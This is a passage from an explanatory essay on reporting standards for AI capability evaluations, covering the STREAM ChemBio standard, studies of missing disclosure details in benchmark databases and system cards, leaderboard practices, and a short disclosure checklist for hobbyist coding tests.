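The most detailed reporting rules come from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for how AI companies should report tests of chemical and biological abilities. At a minimum, a company has to state how it prompted the model, how it sampled answers, and which tools and harness it used. Full credit also requires details such as example prompts where possible, how the company designed its prompts, and the limits on time or tokens. Further criteria cover the model version, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and results under alternative conditions. A company that tested no alternatives has to say so.

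Most of this would apply to coding tests with little change. McCaslin and colleagues also provide a sample table for an invented model, which scores 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% with more resources and the best of five answers. The last step changes both the resources and the number of answers, so a reader can't tell which caused the 11-point gain. A company that followed this example closely would meet the standard without resolving that ambiguity.

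### How far practice meets the standards

Public records of test results fall far short of these standards. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with a few basic details needed to repeat it, such as the sampling temperature and maximum reply length. For tests of agents, they also looked for the harness, the plan and the limits.

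At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Every agent test lacked the plan and the limits. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic details, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

These figures describe what reached a shared database. A developer's original document could include details that were not copied over, so the true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher. Someone comparing scores in such a database would still be missing those details.

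Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Among 181 groups of results that came from several organisations, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so not all of these differences need an explanation.

AI companies describe their own tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares STREAM with the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped to write STREAM.

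At least one card partly met 16 of the 23 criteria the comparison covered, but individual tests met fewer. The best-documented test in each card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI, 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google. None of the cards gave full details of elicitation.

Reed and colleagues chose these cards because they were among the most detailed of their time, so other companies were probably disclosing less. But the cards are well over a year old, and all the tests in question were about chemistry and biology, so the cards are weak evidence of what the same companies now disclose about harness, effort and attempts in coding tests.

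In one of their examples, taken from OpenAI's card, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test where the model had to pick one correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, where the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that someone who read only the card would have missed.

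Some recent results come with more information. CAISI, the NIST centre responsible for the AI 800-2 draft, included error bars and a methods appendix in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The Princeton leaderboard lists the harness and cost beside each score, although the team has paused adding new models so it can work on measuring reliability.

A coding leaderboard from the company Snorkel AI lists the harness, its version and the effort level. In the harness Codex, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 31.6% at extra-high effort and 29.1% at medium, on the measure used for ranking. The higher setting cost almost three times as much. The two rows also list different versions of Codex, so the 2.5-point difference may not be due to effort alone. Readers can see this only because Snorkel AI published the version numbers.

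### A minimal version for small tests

All this may seem too much for someone who wants to test a model in an evening and blog about it. NAAIMES acknowledges that testers with few resources have to prioritise, and treats what to put first as an open question.

The cost of running the models is often not the main obstacle. Advent of Code attempts can cost much less than those of Kapoor and colleagues, who spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or nearly $2 each. The strict twelve-language series of February 2026 cost $24.50 for about 650 attempts, or roughly 4 cents each, with extended reasoning switched off. At that price, the 480 attempts in the sample report would cost about $18. Longer reasoning would raise the cost.

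The tester's time is scarcer. Repeating runs, searching for better setups and reading transcripts all take hours. Most of the disclosure list takes only minutes, because the tester already knows the answers. A small test could reasonably report just the following:

1. The model's full name, the app or harness, the effort setting and the date.
2. The prompt, copied in full, and any later messages to the model.
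3. Whether the model could run code, open the puzzle input and learn that an answer was wrong.
4. The limits on attempts and time, and any help from the tester.
5. The result for each puzzle, with wrong answers, crashes and timeouts listed separately.
6. The number of runs and the other setups tried, even if the answers are "one" and "none".

In a blog post, most of this fits into a few sentences:

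> I ran Model M (November 3 version, default effort) once on all 12 days, in its maker's own coding agent. It could run code, open the input and submit answers, and I set no time limit. It earned 22 of 24 stars. It stopped early on day 9 but solved part one after I told it to carry on. Its programs for part two were too slow, and it never reached the last star. I tried no other setup. The prompt and the results for each day are below.

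This supports a claim about one run in one setup, which is enough for most such posts. If the tester has another hour, it is probably best to run the whole event again under the same setup, because that would give a first idea of how much the score changes by chance.
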